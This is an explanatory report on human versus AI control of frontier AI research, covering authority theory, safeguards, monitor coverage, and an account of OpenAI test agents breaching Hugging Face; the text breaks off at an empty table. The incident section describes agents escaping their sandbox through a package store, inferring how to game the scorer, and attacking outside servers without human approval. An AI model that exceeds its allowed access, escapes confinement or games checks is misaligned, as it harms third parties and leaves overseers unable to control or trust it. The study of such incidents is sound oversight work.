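# Who Controls the Direction of AI Development, and the Risk of Using AI in Critical Settings Without Safeguards

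## What it means to control AI development, and what counts as a safeguard

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems performed one narrow task. A small number of companies, called frontier laboratories, build them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These laboratories now use their own models to do part of the research that produces the next models. Agents do much of this work. They are AI models that take actions by themselves over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Hospitals, armies and welfare offices also use AI for decisions where an error can cause someone to lose their life, liberty or income.

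The question of who directs AI development, people or AI systems, is closely linked to the question of how much danger people create by using AI in critical settings without adequate safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to guide, lists the sectors where AI failures or misuse pose especially serious risks, including government decision-making, critical infrastructure and AI development itself. A laboratory that lets AI agents do its research is therefore already using AI in a high-stakes setting.

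### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a new model starts with research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this research as a loop. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments to test the best ones, run the experiments and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. An idea might be a technique for improving performance or a guess about why a model behaves oddly. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and collecting data. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in when they appear.

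Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while a training algorithm adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They alternate between refining and testing until the results meet their specification. Next they connect the model to other components, such as a chat window, web access and content filters. They then release the system, monitor it and update it. The stages overlap, and different organisations sometimes carry out different ones.

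The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Releasing a system brings in deployers other than the developer. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, for example, the hospital is the deployer and the firm that sold it is the developer. A laboratory that uses its own unreleased model for research is both, so no outside customer has its own reasons to ask how well the model works.

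### Four functions and one imagined release

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides control over AI development into four parts. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Execution is doing the work once somebody has set the goal, for instance writing the research code or generating training data. Review is watching agents for harmful behaviour and judging whether their plans and results are any good. Authorisation is deciding whether to go ahead with a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Such steps include starting a costly pre-training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and loosening the oversight of agents.

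Imagine a laboratory called Corvid. In January its chief scientist sets a direction by deciding that the next model should be able to handle week-long software projects. Her goal leaves open which of several hundred experiments to run. An AI agent ranks them, and the team runs the top twenty without reading the rest of the list. The chief scientist can truthfully say she set the direction, but some of it now comes from the agent.

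Agents then write nearly all of the training code and produce much of the practice data, while engineers start the training run and keep the machines working. A monitoring model reads the agents' logs and flags anything that looks suspicious, another model condenses the flags, and two employees read the result. A separate team tests the finished model for dangerous skills, using questions that an agent drafted. On a Monday in October, a committee of executives receives a thirty-page summary for a launch that Thursday. Its members ask sensible questions, get sensible answers and approve the launch.

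Who controlled the release depends on what "control" means. The chief scientist set the goal, the agents did the work, a monitoring model backed by two employees checked it, and the committee gave permission. Someone who insists that humans remain in charge is probably thinking of the committee, while someone who says that AI now builds itself is thinking of the training code. These two people could disagree about who is in control while agreeing on all the facts. Control of a single function can also be a matter of degree, so researchers grade AI's part in a task on a scale of automation levels, from AL0 for no involvement to AL5 for full autonomy.

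### The right to decide and the power to decide

The committee's approval raises a further difficulty, and economists had a theory of it long before there were AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks the project that is best for her. If only he knows, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

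*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her best project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself, and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree: it is the share of *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose, for illustration, that the superior is so busy that *E* is 0.1, while the subordinate studies the matter closely and *e* is 0.9. She makes an informed choice 10% of the time, he effectively decides 81% of the time, and they do nothing the other 9%. She signs off on every project that goes ahead. If *α* is 0.9, she gets about 83% of the best possible value before counting her own effort. If *α* is 0.2, she gets about 26%. She approves his proposals just as readily in both cases, because a project of some value to her is better than none. It is therefore rational for a busy superior to rubber-stamp proposals,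 and her approval is almost no evidence of whether a proposal served her interests.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Corvid's committee, with its thirty pages and three days, is in much the same position. Pistillo and colleagues apply the theory to frontier laboratories and warn that formal human authorisation may not guarantee that a human makes the decision.

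Formal authority still matters in this theory, because a superior who informs herself can always overrule her subordinate. Organisations delegate because the subordinate's added initiative partly makes up for the superior's loss of control. But two of the theory's assumptions seem doubtful for AI. The first is that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, worth something to the superior. An AI agent whose goals conflicted with the company's might propose something worse than doing nothing, and in that case a committee that doesn't understand what it is signing would do better to refuse by default. The second is that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it, whereas AI models sometimes present false information as fact.

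Practical control depends on more than who has the right to sign off. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the people responsible must be able to see that something is wrong, have time to act, and have a practical way to halt or restrict the system. The paper rightly adds that control need not mean approving every action by hand, since tight permissions and tested emergency procedures can provide much of it. Chan and colleagues similarly define oversight of AI research as requiring both an understanding of the process and informed control over it. They call the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap."

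The control described so far operates inside one organisation. It neither implies control of the whole field's direction nor follows from it. Even if every laboratory could halt its own models within seconds, the field could still develop in a direction that none of them would have chosen, because each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Bengio and colleagues define this kind of race to the bottom as competition that drives actors to cut back safety precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step. Conversely, one company might briefly lose control of a model while governments and investors continued to steer the field through laws, money and access to chips.

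Writers also differ on what counts as losing control. Pistillo and colleagues include temporary losses. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which excludes short episodes. They also describe a passive form, in which no system escapes but people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. The wider definition seems more practical, since short episodes are the ones people can still learn from.

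### Safeguards, in the order in which they act

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits or reverses harm from an AI system. This definition includes what a hospital or a welfare office can do after something has gone wrong, which some writers exclude by using the word only for prevention.

The earliest safeguards act before anyone uses the system. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, and both developers and deployers can test the result. But performance in tests doesn't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release.

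Another safeguard is to limit an agent's permissions. An agent without a password to the payments system can't empty the account. The strictest version, called sandboxing, is to run the agent in a closed environment from which it can't directly affect the outside world. These limits work even if the model behaves badly, provided it can't bypass them. But they also restrict the work an agent can do, so there is steady pressure to loosen them a little.

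Human approval means that a person must agree before the system's proposal takes effect (a "human in the loop"). This approval may not be a real check, because people tend to accept a machine's advice even when their own judgement or the evidence should overrule it (automation bias). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer is by definition someone who can intervene but is not needed for every decision, like a supervisor watching a production line. That definition seems too strict, because a radiologist who studies every scan before confirming the computer's reading is surely providing oversight. But the paper is right that a person who must approve each decision and does so without judgement adds no oversight, and that an attentive supervisor outside the loop may provide more.

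Monitoring takes place while the system runs, and without a way to stop the system, it only produces a record. Pistillo and colleagues point out that its value depends on the total time from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. Agents act fast, and they can keep acting throughout that time.

Stopping and reversing include shutting a system down, withdrawing its access and restoring what it changed. These powers can be unusable in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may have the right to switch a system off but no acceptable way to continue an essential service afterwards. Some harm, such as the leak of a medical file, cannot be reversed.

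Redress gives people who have already been harmed an explanation, a correction, an appeal or compensation. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* summarises a memorandum on US federal agencies' use of AI, which directs agencies to give people negatively affected by high-impact AI decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal. People can seek redress only if they find out that there is something to appeal against, and they may not find out when software made the decision.

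Any of these measures can fail, so engineers combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If the model that monitors an agent has the same blind spots as the agent, two layers may protect little better than one. Developers and deployers also share responsibility for safety. The developer usually controls the training and early tests, while the deployer decides what the system may access, who approves its output and whom an injured person can contact. Each can easily assume that the other has dealt with a risk.

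### When a safeguard is adequate

An adequate safeguard fits the size of the possible harm and has been shown to work in the setting where people use the system.

The condition about size is reasonable, since a spelling checker does not need a review board, but it is hard to apply. The White House memorandum sets requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which, as the National Law Review explains, the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, train people to oversee them and offer remedies or appeals. Much therefore depends on who decides which uses are high-impact. FedScoop (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported that the US government's personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation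 of job applicants unlikely to fall into this category. That may be a reasonable reading of the rule, but an organisation that wants to use a tool has an interest in judging its effects to be modest.

Human oversight is one safeguard, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as effective if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is, counting any harm that human intervention itself introduces. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for overseers from earlier work. Overseers need causal power, meaning they can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning they can understand what is going on. They also need enough self-control to do the job attentively, and intentions that fit the role. A tired clerk with a quota to meet may be able to stop the system but may not meet the other three requirements.

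These requirements help in designing oversight, but testing is needed to show whether it works. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws, such as a piece of code with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They would test authorisation in the same way, by sending decision-makers flawed proposals and recording how many they override. Other fields already use similar tests. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Such tests probably overstate how well people perform, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

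The same safeguard can be sound in one setting and useless in another. For example, a nurse with four patients may check an alarm properly when a nurse with fourteen can't. Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the varied real uses of general-purpose AI, which leaves many safeguards unproven. An unproven safeguard may well work, but it doesn't count as adequate yet. This standard is harsh for a tool that drafts emails but about right for one that selects targets.

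### Five questions for every case

The four functions and the power to stop give five questions that fit a laboratory as well as a welfare office:

1. Who set the goal?
2. Who did the work?
3. Who checked it?
4. Who authorised it?
5. Who could stop it?

Each question about control has a formal answer, usually in a policy document or contract, and a practical one, which depends on who had the necessary information and time. When the two answers differ, the practical one is the better guide to who was in control, though the formal one may still determine who is to blame.

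Who can stop a system is a separate question because the people who check or authorise it often can't halt it later. The committee that approved the launch of Corvid's model can withdraw it the next morning if it runs only on Corvid's servers. But if Corvid has published the weights for anyone to download, the committee can stop only Corvid's own copies, even though its formal powers are the same.

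## Who does and who directs the research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research and development AI agents carry out. The figures are fairly informative about who does the work, but much less so about who decides what the work should be. The two are easy to confuse because a task that AI "leads" sounds like one it is in charge of.

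### What it means for AI to lead a task

The scale of automation levels runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), with AL1 and AL2 covering lighter kinds of help. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction, while people make the judgement calls and combine the parts. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents do most of the task from start to finish in response to a high-level request, while people supervise, redirect the work when needed and approve the result.

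Suppose an engineer at Corvid, the imaginary laboratory, notices that the new model has become worse at chemistry. At AL3 she might ask an agent for a script that compares the old and new answers, read the output, form a theory and ask for another test. At AL4 she would ask the agent to find out what went wrong and get a diagnosis and a proposed repair two days later. The agent would choose the steps, but she would have set the question and could still reject the answer. At AL5 the agent would investigate the problem without anyone needing to ask.

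Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Pistillo and colleagues report that the share was under 1% in February. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least does large parts of it under close direction. By these estimates, AI leads about a quarter of the work and does large parts of roughly another two-thirds under close direction. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.

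The 26% figure is a rough estimate, because a company has to divide its research into tasks and judge how closely people directed each one. The difference between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of degree. If an engineer makes one high-level request and then sends the work back six times, the task could be rated at either level. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for imprecise rating to explain, but conclusions shouldn't depend much on whether the true level is 20% or 30%.

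Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's internal data, says the company has not reached that point.

### The work itself

Programming has changed most. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic put the share above 80% by May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a company figure of more than 90% for November.

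The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also somewhat too high.

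In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested settings one by one, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days of work.

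On the most open-ended tasks of this kind, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, fifty percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another Claude model scores each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections. This is a reasonable measure of how often engineers had to step in, but some sessions may count as successes because the engineers didn't notice mistakes.

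Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

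OpenAI instead reports how much work agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026, so agents supplied about 85% of the total. This measure counts work on bad ideas as much as work on good ones, and it is uncertain how such measures relate to research progress. The 5.7 figure also cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because each company chooses what to disclose and how to measure it.

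### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still far behind skilled people in choosing goals. It tried to measure research judgement using 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a test. In each session, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the AI had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

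This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic picked moments at which the human's choice left room for improvement, and it acknowledges that the comparison is therefore not like for like. A model could win most of these contests and still make worse decisions than the same researcher over a whole week. Even against choices that had turned out to be detours, the best model did not win in more than a third of cases. With only 129 cases, chance could raise or lower either percentage by eight or nine points. The judge is also a Claude model, which may prefer steps proposed by other Claude models. The improvement between the two models is more interesting than either score, because the selection of cases affected both models equally.

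In another project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents ran the research from beginning to end. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor, *F*, was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling, *C*, was that of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method with performance *R* therefore closed a share of the gap equal to

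(*R* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, closed 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. The winning result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic describes direction-setting as the only meaningful human role. But the definition used here includes deciding which experiments to run, so people and agents shared the direction-setting. People kept the part that mattered most for the company's priorities, because nothing in the project would have led the agents to consider whether weak supervision was worth studying.

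Claude is weak at choosing goals, but how much this limits its influence depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most advances in between come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with mediocre taste could still produce much of the field's progress. The argument seems right about the amount of progress, but it doesn't settle who directs it, because somebody still has to decide what all the small advances should work towards.

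### How much of the agents' work people read

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, a transcript being the record of one agent session. Pistillo and colleagues combine this with the company's statement that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand:

- At two flags per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week. At one per thousand, they imply 100 million.
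- People read about 50 of the transcripts, which is one flag in 2,000.
- As a share of everything, that is between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or one transcript in every one to two million.

These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, the same authors infer from company reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions receive further review.

The tiny percentages are somewhat misleading by themselves. Software filters and summarises the flags to find the transcripts most worth reading, so the 50 are not a random sample. Engineers also direct and review the work they ask for, which adds further human scrutiny. Reading a much larger share would be impractical, because even 1% would occupy more than 2,000 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per transcript.

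A single project can also produce more text than anyone could read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. They produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody had to read it all because a computer could verify the finished proof, but no such checker exists for decisions about which research to fund or which safety test to trust.

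It therefore matters whether the monitors pick out the right 50 and whether the people who read them recognise a problem. The organisation of Pistillo and colleagues has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent records, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

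Code review has also become partly automatic. An AI reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before the company merges it. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The reviewer is useful because the engineers who wrote the code had missed all of these bugs, but other safeguards would still be needed to catch the remaining two-thirds.

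### An outside estimate of the pace

People can't read and decide faster just because agents produce more, so the speed of research affects how much control people have over it. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It said that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely.

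METR then took a closer look, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the news site Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

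METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on many benchmarks. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

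METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It more confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life."

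All of this applies to tasks specified well enough for software to grade. Progress on messier work may well be slower. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The public cannot check the most important evidence, so outsiders have to take the central finding largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR it removed most of what the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern for a company in a race, and withholding the material may even serve safety. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether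 METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

There is some reason to prefer METR's version to Anthropic's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Readers of that version could not have known that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

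Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

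Much of the disagreement about whether AI progress is accelerating comes from differences in which models people can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

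A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the working life of a researcher, as Cotra shows with a simple model. Capability is the product of training compute and what she calls compute multipliers, meaning the better algorithms and architectures that researchers discover. Growth rates of a product add up. If discoveries supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth, and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the total requires discoveries to come faster by a factor of

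*k* = 1 + 1/*s*

*k* is 3 when *s* is one half and 2.5 when *s* is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it. Discoveries also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply the researchers' labour by *k*², or 4 to 9. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, so her rough guess is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

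The answer depends on assuming equal weights. If labour had a weight of 70%, tripling discoveries would take about 4.8 times the labour instead of 9 times. Even then, each researcher would be responsible for several times as much work as before, with the same number of hours to understand it.

### Have the laboratories handed over the decisions?

In their report on handoff, Pistillo and colleagues make the strongest claim about control. They argue that no laboratory can guarantee that its agents are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend, yet laboratories delegate more and more research to these agents. They therefore see a significant chance that a laboratory will eventually put a misaligned agent in charge of part of its research without knowing it. Such an agent could influence its successor's training and distort the tests meant to reveal the problem, and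 each generation could pass its faults on to a more capable one.

The report is inconsistent about how far this handoff has already gone. Its summary infers from the 26% figure that laboratories increasingly hand over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment. But the body describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff, with people still setting the higher-level directions and senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still making the consequential go or no-go decisions.

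The body of the paper is better supported. AL4 work by definition starts from a human request and ends with human approval, so a rise in AL4 work cannot by itself show that people have given up either one. They have given up the small choices in between. The paper makes the same point in a footnote, which says that AI leadership of a task plausibly relieves people of granular decisions.

A better argument for the summary's worry is that agents now influence the evidence decision-makers receive. They generate data and environments for testing new models, and they filter, summarise and analyse the findings. A committee may therefore decide on the basis of material that agents selected. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it would keep formal authority, but real authority would shift to whoever prepared that material. Laboratories have also admitted that teams may accept code changes they don't fully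 understand. The public figures cannot show how far authority has shifted, because they measure who performs tasks and not whose judgement shaped the decision.

The argument about misaligned successors is harder to assess. Its first step is solid, since the laboratories concede that nobody has solved alignment. The evidence offered for it also includes a case in which standard tests failed to distinguish production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This shows that a laboratory could miss a misaligned model, but not how often one arises or whether its faults would carry over to a new model despite the many other influences on that model's training. "Significant chance" is therefore a judgement rather than an estimate, though it seems a reasonable one to plan around.

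The pressure to delegate further is easier to demonstrate. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If people account for a share *h* of the total time and AI becomes *a* times as fast at the rest, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

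1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*)

With *h* at 0.8, an infinitely fast agent would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas removing the wait for people would make it five times as fast. The company would gain less than that, because an engineer can work on one session while another waits. Still, as agents get faster, people account for a larger and more noticeable share of the delay. The 80% figure is also evidence that people were still heavily involved when Anthropic measured it.

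People can also still stop the work, but not instantly. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that.

### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues point out that automating AI research does not necessarily widen the gap between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and a company can watch them continuously, which employees would never accept. If agents write the code, researchers have more time to check it, and capable agents may make fewer mistakes.

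But researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Agents also generate more work to check per hour, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential, so the need for oversight can grow while researchers become less able to provide it. Researchers may also spend the time they save on making models more capable. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that oversight is falling further behind the need for it, but they don't prove it, since a few well-chosen reviews could be more useful than thousands of careless ones.

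Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, what permissions agents have, and how often AI contributes to high-stakes decisions. Companies would also count attempts by AI systems to subvert research and check past work for AI-made errors that got past review. The paper recommends interpreting these measures together, because wider use of AI in important decisions would be less worrying if defects were becoming rarer, but a serious warning if defects were also increasing.

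Pistillo and colleagues focus on decisions. They want companies to report the automation level for each type of research task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A company-wide average can hide such cases, because the 26% could be spread evenly, with people steering some part of every project, or it could consist of entire projects that AI leads throughout. They also want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion, which decisions the companies reserve for people, and any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

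They would also measure delays, because a surge of alarms could overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and they continued to read 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. Nobody has shown that staff could work fast enough in an emergency, though they would presumably work faster than usual.

None of these measures directly tests whether people understand what they approve, which is half of Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight. A comprehension audit could test this. An auditor would pick approved changes and research plans at random and ask the person who signed off on each to explain, without help from a model, what it does and what would have made them refuse it. Poor answers would reveal rubber-stamping even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The audit would have to include senior decision-makers, since an engineer may understand a change that the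 executive who authorises its release does not.

It also matters who collects the numbers. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. Pistillo and colleagues cite this in arguing that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. They want a US government centre for AI standards to draw up common measures, and independent assessors to examine what the companies report. Companies would also have less commercial reason to redact evidence if they reported it confidentially to officials, because competitors would not see it.

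## The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. The breach is better evidence about control than figures on how much research agents carry out, which describe ordinary days at a laboratory. It shows who noticed when agents went beyond the limits people had set, and how long it took to stop them.

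### The task and the limits

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role, it explained that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden the models' full abilities.

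Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. It could install software from an internal package store and attack its assigned target. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. About 95% of the agents in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate.

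Many of the tasks may have been impossible. They included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. If so, models had probably reached some earlier "correct" answers in unintended ways. OpenAI's scoring would not have detected this because it checked only the flag.

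### From a request for help to an attack

Agents stuck on their tasks discovered they could leave notes for one another in the package store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. The store had internet access so it could fetch software, and agents exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet themselves.

Within hours the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking their targets. Submitting these flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had been obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI said in its first statement that they were looking for test solutions. METR's explanation seems better, because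 the agents already had the answers.

About 700 agents joined the attack. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets.

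The agents divided up the work and developed their own system of authorisation, which resembled a chain of command but involved no human approval. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others posted holds and vetoes, though one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

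### Who could have acted, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who was in a position to act |
|---|---|---|
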